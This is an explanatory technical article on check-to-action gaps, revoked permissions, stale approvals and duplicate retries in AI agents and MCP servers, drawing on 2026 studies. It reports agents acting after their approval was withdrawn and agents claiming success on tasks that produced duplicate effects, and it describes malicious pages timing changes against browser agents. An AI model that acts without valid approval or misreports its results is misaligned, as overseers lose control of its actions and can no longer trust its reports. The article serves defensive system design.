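Agents lengthen the time between the check and the action. A conventional script might read the balance and write the refund a few milliseconds later, whereas an agent runs a language model between the two steps. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts a typical reasoning step at 5 to 15 seconds. The agent may also read the returns policy, hand part of the work to a subagent, or wait for the manager to return and approve the refund.

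Until recently, few researchers had studied the gap between check and action in agents. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) found that only two of 39 papers covered it, and noted that researchers treat it separately from threats to MCP, although the underlying problem is the same.

### The gap in everyday tasks

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, started from 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a test suite in which agents handle banking, travel, Slack messages and office work. They dropped tasks about hidden instructions and tasks with fewer than two tool calls, since a gap between check and action requires at least two calls. For each of the remaining 66 tasks, they read the correct sequence of calls and labeled the task vulnerable if one call read something, such as a calendar, and a later call depended on it staying the same. They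 labeled 56 tasks vulnerable, which means only that a change between the calls could have spoiled them.

They tried three defenses on an agent that used GPT-4o:

- **Rewriting the request.** A model rephrased the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. Vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53.
- **Monitoring the calls.** GPT-4o read the tools' descriptions and marked risky pairs, and a program stopped the agent when it was about to complete one. This detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in AgentDojo's own solutions but only 14% in the agent's plans.
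- **Fusing tools.** A single tool made both calls of a risky pair, so the model no longer had to think between them. In the Slack tasks, the average gap fell from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three in place, the share of executed sequences with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, and the average gap fell by 95%, from 1.77 seconds to 0.08 seconds.

The 12% is hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans, which are 83% of the tasks, and Lilienthal and Hong don't explain the difference. The figure may count only what the monitor detected, since a monitor that catches 14% of those plans would flag about eight tasks, or 12% of 66. Either way, a drop from 12% to 8% is about three tasks, so the shorter gap between check and action is the more solid result.

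### A shorter gap is still open

A fused tool makes its two calls quickly, but another program can still change the data between them. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by running sixteen operations, such as granting a role or deleting a file, on a real database while other programs changed the same records.

In one test, another program made its change exactly between a last-moment check and the write. Every harmful change got through, making the result unsafe in five of the eleven test conditions (45.5%), the same as with no check. In a second test, the changes came at random times. Without a check, up to 66% of attempted writes were unsafe in one of the busiest settings, while with the last-moment check the rate never exceeded 0.2%.

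A last-moment check therefore prevents most accidents, but it does not protect against a change made between the check and the action, whether the timing is accidental or deliberate. Conditional writes, which check and change the record in one step, allowed no unsafe results in either test.

### Web pages that change before the click

A browser agent has the same problem within a single action. It looks at the page, decides what to click, and clicks several seconds later on a page that may have changed.

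Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source browser agents on nine constructed pages and five real websites. Some pages moved their buttons or covered them with a pop-up. Others changed a price or the remaining stock, or let a login code expire. In one case, the agent was supposed to buy a plane ticket for no more than $600, but the price rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was processing.

Seven agents failed all 14 cases. The other three failed the nine that involved changed data or expired codes, but not the five with moving buttons. Those three refer to a button by its identity in the page's code instead of its position on the screen, so a pop-up in the same place doesn't receive the click. The cases vary in seriousness. In one, an agent fails if it reports a stock price that is a few seconds old.

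The defense monitors the page while the model thinks. Just before each click, it checks for changes to the page's structure, text or layout. If it finds any, it cancels the click and alerts the user. When Jiang and colleagues added it to one of the agents and ran each case ten times, the share of cases with a failure fell from 100% to 0%. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step. Telling the model in the prompt to be careful about page changes made no measurable difference.

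But a defense that canceled every click would also have scored 0%. Many pages change constantly for harmless reasons, such as a new advertisement, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this can cause unnecessary interruptions but don't report how often.

About 0.13 seconds also remain between the check and the click. If the agent's thinking time is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of *R* seconds and the remaining gap lasts *w* seconds, the probability that a single page change falls in the gap is at most *w*/*R*. The agent took between 10 and 15 seconds, so the upper bound is 0.13/5, or 2.6%. In two stress tests of 1,000 attempts each, deliberately timed changes succeeded twice in one and three times in the other. The risk to one shopper is small, but a malicious page with many visitors would still succeed against some of them.

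Closing the gap completely would require browser support. Jiang and colleagues suggest letting an agent submit a click together with a condition, so that the browser clicks only if the condition still holds. Even then, the page might show an old price, so the shop's own system would still have to check the price.

### Access that the manager withdraws

Permissions go out of date too. Suppose the shop's agent receives an access token at 2:00 that lasts 60 minutes, and the manager withdraws its access at 2:05. Many services check only a token's signature and expiry time, without contacting the authorization server that issued it. Such a service accepts the agent's calls until 3:00. At a rate of 200 refunds per eight-hour day, the agent could issue about 23 more refunds in those 55 minutes.

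The simplest remedy is a shorter token lifetime. With five-minute tokens, the agent could continue for five minutes at most. But the client would need twelve times as many tokens, and an outage at the authorization server would stop the agent within minutes. A shorter lifetime also helps only if the authorization server confirms at each renewal that the agent still has access.

With a live check, the service checks the token with the authorization server on every call. Judging by Lee and Lee's timings, the delay hardly matters for a refund. A bigger problem is that the service now depends on the authorization server and has to refuse calls when that server doesn't respond. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) also points out that checking at each access can make a job fail partway through and require a partial rollback. If the agent loses access after canceling an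 order but before refunding it, a person has to finish the job.

The third remedy is a revocation signal, which the authorization server sends to every service when the manager withdraws access. The services then don't have to check with the server on every call, but each one has to keep a list of withdrawn tokens, and a service that is offline misses the signal.

Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, compares these options with a token that is good for a fixed number of calls. Parakhin works for Okta, which sells login software. The simulated agent made 100 calls per second:

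| How the withdrawal takes effect | Most calls accepted afterwards | Calls in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| The token expires | Speed × token lifetime | 6,000 |
| The service checks on use | Speed × (network delay + checking delay) | 2,400 |
| The authorization server sends a signal | Speed × network delay | 500 |
| The token runs out of calls | The number of calls it allows | 50 |

The numbers follow almost directly from the assumptions, which include a 60-second lifetime, a 5-second network delay and a budget of 50 calls. A 5-second delay is long compared with the milliseconds in Lee and Lee's test. An agent that reasons before each call also won't make 100 calls per second, though a large group of agents might.

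A limit on calls holds however fast the agent works, but it requires counting the calls, and services that accept the same token need a shared count. With a limit of fifty calls, an agent could still issue fifty $100 refunds and cost the shop $5,000, so a token for refunds should allow far fewer calls.

Even a live check leaves a small gap if the permission is stored in one system and the data in another. When Zheng and colleagues withdrew permission between the authorization check and the write, the write went through every time. When permissions changed at random times, at most 0.5% of the writes were unsafe.

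### Cached tool lists

MCP clients also keep old information about tools. Since July 2026, servers have had to include a `ttlMs` field in their replies to `tools/list`, which tells the client how many milliseconds it may reuse the list. Model Context Protocol's *TTL for list results*, the proposal behind the field, explains that clients previously had no way to know how stable a list was.

If the shop's server sets `ttlMs` to 300,000, its clients can reuse the tool list for five minutes. If the manager removes the agent's access to `refund_order` one minute into that period, the tool may stay in the model's list for another four minutes, and the model may request refunds with it. The server has to refuse those calls, because the cached list only records which tools the server offered earlier.

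Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) lets the server change its tools before the caching period ends, and a notice of the change overrides the remaining time. If an error prevents the client from fetching a new list after the period ends, the client may keep using the old one, and the specification sets no maximum age for it.

A second field, `cacheScope`, controls sharing. If the server marks a list as public, a gateway may show the same copy to callers with different access tokens, so a caller may see tools it was never allowed to use. The specification requires servers to apply access controls to each tool and not to rely on `cacheScope` for this. By default, the official Python library marks a list as immediately stale and not shareable by clients, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*.

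### Approvals that go out of date

A person's approval may not hold when the action runs, either because the program runs something other than what the person approved or because the facts behind the approval have changed.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 published and corrected flaws in three agent products. In 12, the product did something the approval didn't cover, such as running a command with different arguments, even though nothing had changed since the approval. In the other five, something changed between the approval and the action, such as the contents of an approved script. LangChain and OpenHands, two popular toolkits for building agents, also ran approved calls without rereading the approval or the outside data in the versions the paper examined.

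The manager's approval should therefore name the exact arguments and the version of the data she saw:

```json
{
  "approved_by": "support-manager",
  "operation": "refund_order",
  "arguments": { "order_id": "1042", "amount": 80 },
  "order_version": 7,
  "expires": "2026-12-05T15:10:00Z",
  "uses": 1
}
```

If the agent changes the amount, the approval no longer matches. The approval also lapses if the colleague's $50 refund moves the order to version 8, and the manager then gets a new approval request with the current balance.

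*Loop Engineering* (2026) has the same rule for coding agents. An approval *r* is valid in the current state *G* only if *r*.version = *H*(*G*), where *H*(*G*) identifies the current code. The approver, action and target must also match, and the approval must be unexpired and unused. If someone adds a line of code after the review, the approval lapses, even if the proposed change keeps the same name. *HGC* (2026) adds a second check immediately before sending. Its approval lets a program send one particular request at most once, and the program loses that right as it sends.

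The model shouldn't supply the version number. Zheng and colleagues found that one small model, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different version from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its proposals. If the wrong number matches the changed record's version, the test passes. Across the three models in the main test, letting the model supply the number allowed unsafe writes in 4.9% of cases. No unsafe writes occurred when the software around the model recorded the version at lookup and filled it in.

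One version number may not cover everything the approval depends on. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a company blocks a vendor after somebody has approved a payment on its invoice. The approval should lapse, even though the invoice and the amount are unchanged. Similarly, the shop's fraud team might flag the customer's account without changing order 1042. The approval would then need to also name the account's version, or the order system would have to check the flag.

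A check can also be too strict and cancel a good approval after a harmless change. In Zheng and colleagues' test, a version check blocked 80% of the writes that followed a harmless change. A check of specific conditions, such as "the snapshot is still valid", blocked none of them. But it let through all five hazards that nobody had written a condition for, while the version check caught three. The shop could use a version number that changes only with payments and refunds, so that a new note on the order doesn't cancel the approval. If every small edit sends the manager another prompt, she will probably read the prompts less carefully.

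The order system also has to test all the conditions against the same approval. Suppose one manager approves the refund at version 7. The order then moves to version 8, and a second manager approves the refund but later withdraws her approval. If the program checks separately whether any approval is still live and whether any approval is for the current version, the first approval could pass one check and the second could pass the other. The program would then issue the refund even though version 8 has no live approval. Santos-Grueiro used a computer to check a proof that a system avoids this error if it requires a single approval to meet every condition and the records behind the approvals are accurate.

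### State that passes through the client

When the shop's MCP server asks the customer to confirm a refund, the client repeats the call with her answer, and a different copy of the server may receive it. The server can therefore save its unfinished work in a `requestState` field, which the client must return unchanged.

A dishonest client could alter the field. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) describes how this could make a server skip a confirmation step and act on a different file from the one in the question. A server that relied on the example in Model Context Protocol's *2026 07 28 release candidate* (2026) would be open to this, because the example's state is plain text in a common encoding that anybody can read and rewrite.

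Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) tells servers to treat the returned state as if an attacker controlled it. The rules differ in strength:

| What the server does | Status |
|---|---|
| Protects the state against changes, for example with a cryptographic code, if it affects access or business rules | Required |
| Rejects such state if the protection fails | Required |
| Records the caller and rejects anyone else | Recommended |
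| Sets a short expiry time | Recommended |
| Ties the state to the original request and its important arguments | Recommended |
| Keeps its own record of used state, if an action must happen only once | Required |

The official Python library includes code that seals the state and verifies it on return, as Model Context Protocol's *request_state* documents.

None of these rules covers the data's version. The customer may take ten minutes to confirm her $80 refund, and the colleague may refund $50 in the meantime. The returned state would still be genuine, come from the right caller, and match the original request. An expiry time limits the state's age, but the order can change before then. The shop's server should therefore put the order's version in the protected state and send that version to the order system with the refund.

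### What is left for each check

Only the order system can check the balance and the version in the same transaction as the refund. It can also catch side effects that nobody approved. In Zhang and colleagues' design, the database makes the change provisionally, compares everything that changed with what the person approved, and saves the result only if the two match. On 206 public tasks, this blocked every incorrect change tested and no correct ones.

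The order system can't determine by itself whether an approval stored in another service is still valid. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, in which the approval service issues a short-lived permit for one exact refund and the order system uses it up in the same transaction that makes the refund. If the manager withdraws her approval after the permit is issued, the refund can still go through until the permit expires, so the shop has to decide how many seconds of delay it can accept.

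Earlier signals can also keep an agent from making a bad request. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks in which someone withdrew an approval, or changed a fact behind it, while the agent was working. The instructions told the agents to act only while the approval and its conditions still held. The table counts runs in which the agent made the change anyway, on a service that didn't enforce the rule:

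| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because its provider's filters blocked some tasks. A notice worked much better than a status lookup tool, because most of the models seldom used the tool after the change. Even with a notice, the two smaller models often went ahead with the action, so the service still has to enforce the rule.

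Early refusals are also safer to rely on than early approvals. If a gateway checks a refund against an old balance, a wrong approval may lose the shop money, while a wrong refusal makes the customer wait as the agent looks up the order again. Some reasons for refusal don't go out of date during a task. For example, an $800 request is over the agent's $100 limit whatever happens to the order.

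## What prevents a retried action from taking effect twice?

An agent that gets no reply to a refund request can check whether the refund went through before it tries again. The customer may still be paid twice. Suppose the $30 lamp on order 1042 arrived broken and the customer is keeping the $50 chair. The agent requests a $30 refund, but the request gets stuck in a queue on its way to the order system:

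| Time | Event | Refunded, without a key | Refunded, with the same key on both requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The agent sends the request | $0 | $0 |
| 30 s | The client stops waiting for a reply | $0 | $0 |
| 35 s | The agent looks up the order and finds no refund | $0 | $0 |
| 40 s | The agent sends the request again, and it goes through | $30 | $30 |
| 90 s | The first request reaches the order system | $60 | $30 |

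The lookup at 35 seconds was accurate, because nothing had been refunded yet. The balance test doesn't stop the second refund, since the customer paid $80. With an idempotency key, the order system finds at 90 seconds that it has already issued this refund, so it returns the earlier result.

A version test would also have blocked the late request, but an agent that sends an email or opens a support ticket isn't changing an existing record, so there is no version to compare.

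### Why checking first isn't enough

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) proves two propositions about this problem. The first compares the case where a request is lost and never runs with the case where it runs δ seconds after the timeout. Lookups may lag behind the real data by λ seconds.

Suppose the agent follows a rule that always completes the task within T seconds of the timeout in the first situation. To do that, it must resend the request. In the second situation, the agent sees the same things until the original refund appears in a lookup, so it resends the request there too. Li concludes that the rule always produces a duplicate if δ > T + λ.

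In the timeline, T is 10 seconds, δ is 60 and λ is zero. The condition is stricter than necessary, because the proof works whenever δ + λ > T. A slower lookup therefore makes the problem worse.

The proposition covers actions that are harmful to repeat, on services that don't accept keys. An agent can still avoid a duplicate if it knows that no request takes effect more than Δ seconds after a timeout. It waits Δ + λ seconds, checks for the action's effect, and retries only if it finds none. Few services publish such a limit, according to Li. The agent can also stop and ask a person to investigate, but then it doesn't complete every task by itself.

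The second proposition is that an agent can safely resend a request with the same key until it gets an answer. This produces exactly one effect whether the first attempt got lost, succeeded, arrived late, stopped halfway or arrived twice. It has several conditions:

- Every attempt carries the same key, including the first.
- The service carries out each key at most once and answers repeats with the original outcome.
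- If a batch stops partway, a repeat continues from there.
- The client keeps trying until the service answers.

The service also has to store each key for longer than any copy of the request can be delayed. If the order system deletes keys after 24 hours, it will treat a copy that arrives after 25 hours as a new refund. So a time limit is still needed, but a limit of a day is much easier to guarantee than one of a few seconds.

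### The LIMBO experiment

To measure what agents do, Li built LIMBO, a benchmark with six simulated services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Agents perform tasks such as charging several customers for an invoice. At a chosen call, LIMBO introduces one of twelve kinds of fault. Some are unambiguous, such as an error for sending too many requests. In others, the agent gets the same timeout message whether or not the action took effect. LIMBO records every effect, so a double charge counts as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it.

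Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models. Most episodes used a minimal agent program, and the rest used one of three production programs (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes or Codex CLI). The table shows how often the models caused a duplicate in the minimal program. It omits GPT-4.1, which completed only 87% of its planned runs.

| What happened to the request | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
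| It took effect, but the reply got lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| It took effect, but the service returned an error | 8% | 47% |
| It was still on its way when the client gave up | 56% | About 70% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 75% |

In the first two rows, an immediate lookup could usually show what had happened. After a lost reply, frontier models nearly always checked before retrying, while weaker models often didn't. An error message misled both groups more than a missing reply did.

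In the third row, the request took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it, so even a careful agent could check for its effect too early. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending still caused a duplicate. Almost all of them were using lookups with a known lag, and they waited for that lag to pass but didn't allow for the request itself taking effect late.

In the last row, the agent receives an ordinary success message, so it has no reason to investigate. Only a key on the original request can prevent the duplicate.

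A lookup can even make duplicates more likely. In episodes where the action had taken effect or was about to, frontier models with no way to check asked a simulated human operator for help 87% of the time, and only 13% of the episodes had a duplicate. When the models could check, the duplicate rate was 28% with up-to-date lookups and 31% with lagging ones, because the models relied on the results.

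#### Adding keys

Li then let every action that was unsafe to repeat accept a key and changed nothing else. Duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Agents used keys in 98% of the episodes with a fault, although only the tool descriptions mentioned them. For requests still on their way, duplicates fell from 61% to 9% in the four models tested, and for requests delivered twice, they fell from 74% to 7%.

The remaining duplicates support the condition that every attempt carry the same key. Agents retried a delayed request with its original key 432 times, and none of these retries caused a duplicate. Of the 56 retries whose first attempt had no key, 68% caused one. In two more cases, the agent made a new key for the retry, for instance by adding `-retry1` to the old one, and both retries caused a duplicate.

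#### What other software can do without keys

Many client libraries automatically resend a request after a timeout. When Li added this behavior, the share of episodes that finished the task without a duplicate fell from 72% to 50%. The library had already repeated the action before any sign of a problem reached the model.

A checkpoint that looked for the first effect before allowing a retry helped the weakest of the four models but hardly changed the results of the others. When requests were delayed, however, GPT-6 Sol's duplicates rose from 50% to 71% with the checkpoint. The checkpoint told the model that it would verify any repeat, and the model then asked the human operator for help less often (3% of episodes, down from 12%). But the checkpoint couldn't detect a request that was still on its way either.

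Li also tested an ideal checkpoint with information about those requests that no real client could have. With it, 87% of episodes finished without a duplicate. Nearly all the failures involved requests delivered twice to services that didn't accept keys.

Waiting works if the delay is short and predictable. When delayed requests always took effect after 90 seconds, a program that waited 120 seconds before checking succeeded in 99% of episodes, compared with 91% for agents using keys. But when the delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours, a program that waited an hour succeeded in only 84% of episodes, and the average episode took 50 simulated minutes. Agents using keys succeeded in 92% of episodes and took less than a minute on average.

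#### How far the results carry over

These figures come from simulated services, in episodes where Li deliberately caused a fault, so the 56% is not the share of real refunds that go wrong. Agents caused no duplicates when nothing failed. The averages also depend on the mix of services. Before the change, only two of the eleven kinds of action that were unsafe to repeat accepted a key. Li considers that proportion generous to many real services, but it may be too low for payments, where keys are common.

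Every task also ended with a sentence asking the agent to perform each action exactly once, an instruction users seldom write. Without that sentence, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a lookup could resolve, mostly among weaker models, and from 58% to 71% on delayed requests. Everyday instructions could therefore produce worse results than the table shows.

Li registered the main experiment in advance but added the tests of keys and waiting later, so those tests are exploratory. But the effect of keys is large, follows from how keys work, and appeared in all three production programs. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the only model tested in all three, duplicates fell from 35–37% to zero.

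Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes that had a duplicate. Some of these reports were honest mistakes, because an agent can't tell when the network delivers its request twice. A manager who reads only the agent's summary would miss most duplicates, so the shop should check the order system's records for them.

#### Related tests

Li describes two other benchmarks from 2026 with similar findings. Sun tested five models on identical timeouts, in some of which the action had taken effect without the model being told. The models retried without checking about half the time, unless they had a stable key or a way to look up the outcome. IdempotencyBench, by Gopnal Swamy, used scripted agents instead of language models and found that keys prevent duplicate effects only if they stay the same across retries. Neither benchmark tested requests that take effect after the client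 has moved on, which account for much of the difference in LIMBO between checking and using a key.

### What MCP does when a reply gets lost

LIMBO's services communicated with the production programs through the Model Context Protocol, which has no idempotency key of its own. The keys were part of the tools Li designed.

Each Model Context Protocol (MCP) request has an ID, but the server can't use it to recognize a repeat. The ID only matches a reply to its request, and under the July 2026 version of the protocol, a client that loses the connection before the reply arrives must resend the request under a new ID. If the agent resends its $30 refund request, the server can't distinguish the retry from a request for a second refund.

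Read literally, the rule requires clients to resend every request whose reply got lost, including refunds. It probably means only that a client must use a new ID if it retries. A developer who took it literally would build the automatic retries that did so badly in Li's experiment.

Under the November 2025 version, a server shouldn't treat a disconnection as a cancellation, and it could let the client reconnect and collect the messages it had missed (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The July version removed this because the server would have had to remember each request after the connection failed.

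Closing the reply stream now cancels the request. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) recommends that clients close it after a timeout. The server should then stop working on the request, but it may ignore the cancellation if it has already finished or can't stop. It must not send any further messages about the request, so the client never learns whether the server stopped or completed the work.

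In the timeline, the client would close the stream at 30 seconds. If the Model Context Protocol (MCP) server had already passed the refund request to the next system, stopping its own work wouldn't withdraw that request. The server also may not stop promptly. The official MCP Ruby library doesn't force a tool's code to stop after a cancellation, so a long-running tool has to check for cancellation and exit by itself.

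#### Tasks for long jobs

MCP directs developers to its Tasks extension for work that has to survive a lost connection. The server answers a call with a task ID, which the client can use to ask for the result later, even after a crash. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks Extension* requires the server to save the task before sending this answer.

This protects the client only after it has received the ID. The server creates the ID, so if its first reply is lost, the client has a refund in progress and no way to check its status. The redesigned extension has no command for listing tasks, so the client can't find the task that way either. If it repeats the call, the server may start a second task. Canceling a task doesn't guarantee that the work stops, because the server only has to acknowledge the request.

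#### The idempotent annotation

The annotation that marks a tool as safe to repeat carries no key, and on an ordinary refund tool it would be false.

The shop could prevent a retry from paying a refund twice by adding a required `idempotency_key` to the arguments of `refund_order`. Two calls with identical arguments would then have the same key, and the order system would pay only once. This works under the current protocol, but each server can choose its own name for the argument. A general-purpose client therefore can't tell which argument is the key, so the model normally has to fill it in.

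The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) warns that idempotency is "not directly enforced by MCP", so the client has to handle it, and developers may do this badly or forget. But a client can't ensure idempotency alone, because the idempotency key it creates and sends with each attempt has no effect unless the service checks it.

### Proposals for a standard key

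In *wip* ("work in progress"), a March 2026 proposal for MCP's official Python library, MarlzRana (2026) added an `idempotencyKey` field to tool calls and an option to retry with the same key after a timeout. The code was a demonstration for a group that works on MCP in financial services.

A maintainer closed the proposal the same day because the library can't include a field that the protocol doesn't define, but didn't reject the idea itself. The maintainer explained that the protocol's developers had put off idempotency keys while designing Tasks and assigned them to the transports working group, but that nobody had yet filed a formal proposal. The changes in the July version don't include an idempotency key.

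The web has lacked a standard for longer. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has been working on an `Idempotency-Key` header since at least July 2021, when its *I-D Action* (2021) announced the working group's first draft. The specification is still a draft. The October 2025 version expired in April 2026, and a new one appeared on October 22.

Under the current version, by Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, the client generates the key, preferably at random, and must not reuse it for a request with different contents. The service publishes how long it keeps keys. The draft also recommends a status code for each problem:

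| Situation | Recommended code | What the client should do |
|---|---|---|
| The service requires a key and the request has none | 400 | Add a key |
| The first request with this key is still running | 409 | Wait, then resend it unchanged |
| The key came with different contents before | 422 | Correct the request |

The shop's refund procedure used 409 for the third case, as OpenAI's tests for merchants do. If the draft becomes a standard, one of the two conventions will have to change, or agents will have to keep learning each service's rules.

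Jena and colleagues list Stripe, Adyen and Worldpay among the payment companies that already use a header with this name, even though the standard isn't finished. PayPal calls its header `PayPal-Request-Id`, and Square puts the key in the body of the request. The shop's order system can therefore probably send a key to its payment provider, even though MCP has no standard way for the agent to send one to the order system.

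A finished header standard wouldn't fully solve that problem. Many local MCP servers don't use HTTP, and any server that does would still have to copy the key into its own request to the order system. The draft also warns that a client can't assume a service will honor a key unless it knows the service supports keys. If the service ignores the key, an agent may retry more confidently because it sent one, and cause a duplicate.

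### Who should create the key, and when

The harness should create the key when the agent first decides to make the refund, before sending anything. Only the harness handles every attempt and can store the key without relying on the model. The order system can't create the key because it has no way to determine whether two requests without keys come from one decision or two.

How the harness makes the key determines which mistakes are possible. Suppose the customer bought two $30 lamps, and the second one turns out to be broken an hour after the first refund:

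| How the harness makes the key | Retry of the first refund | Refund for the second lamp |
|---|---|---|
| A new random key for each attempt | May pay twice | Pays correctly |
| A fingerprint of the order and amount | Recognized as a repeat | Wrongly treated as a repeat |
| The same fingerprint with the current minute added | May pay twice if the minute has changed | Pays correctly |
| A random key saved for each decision | Recognized as a repeat | Pays correctly |

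The third row resembles a recipe in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026), which builds the key from the agent's ID, the action's type and contents, and a time "bucket". The recipe is meant to give every attempt at an action the same key, which works if the program calculates the key once and saves it. If the program recalculates the key for each attempt, a retry can fall into the next bucket and get a different key. With one-minute buckets and a retry after 40 seconds, this happens two times in three, assuming the first request is equally likely to come at any point in the minute.

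A fingerprint of the request changes if the model rewords any part of it, such as a note to the customer. A random key doesn't have this problem, but the harness has to save it somewhere that survives a crash.

A retried action can still take effect twice if the idempotency key is saved in the wrong layer. In the *MCP Idempotency Demo* that came with the Python proposal, the client library creates a random key for each tool call and reuses it for its own retries. Suppose every retry times out and the library reports an error. If the model then calls `refund_order` again, the library creates a new key. When the first request finally goes through, the order system receives two different keys and pays both refunds.

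The key should therefore belong to the decision to make a refund, and last for as long as the outcome is unknown:

1. When the model first requests the refund, the harness creates a random key and saves it with the case number and the exact arguments.
2. The harness sends that key with every attempt, even after a restart.
3. If the model requests the same refund again before the outcome is known, the harness reuses the saved key and ignores any key that the model has written.
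4. Once the order system gives a definite answer, the harness closes the record. A later refund gets a new key.

The third step matters even for software that already adds keys. Li's most complete checkpoint attached keys automatically, but 7% of the episodes with delayed requests still ended in a duplicate. Apparently the checkpoint didn't replace keys that the model supplied, so if an agent left the key out of its first attempt and wrote one for the retry, the two requests would have had different keys.

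The model may also change the amount, say from $30 to $25, while the first refund is unresolved. The harness can't reuse the first refund's key, because the order system would reject the different contents. It can't safely make a new key either, because both refunds might go through. The harness should hold the new request until it has resent the first one and received an answer.

Delegation creates the same problem across several agents. Suppose the lead agent asks a helper to refund the lamp, gets no reply and assigns the job to a second helper. If each helper makes its own key, the customer may get $60. AWS recommends passing each subtask the parent job's key, or a key calculated from it in a fixed way. The lead agent's harness could combine the case's key with the label "lamp refund" and give the result to both helpers. The order system would then pay the first request to arrive and treat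 the other as a repeat.
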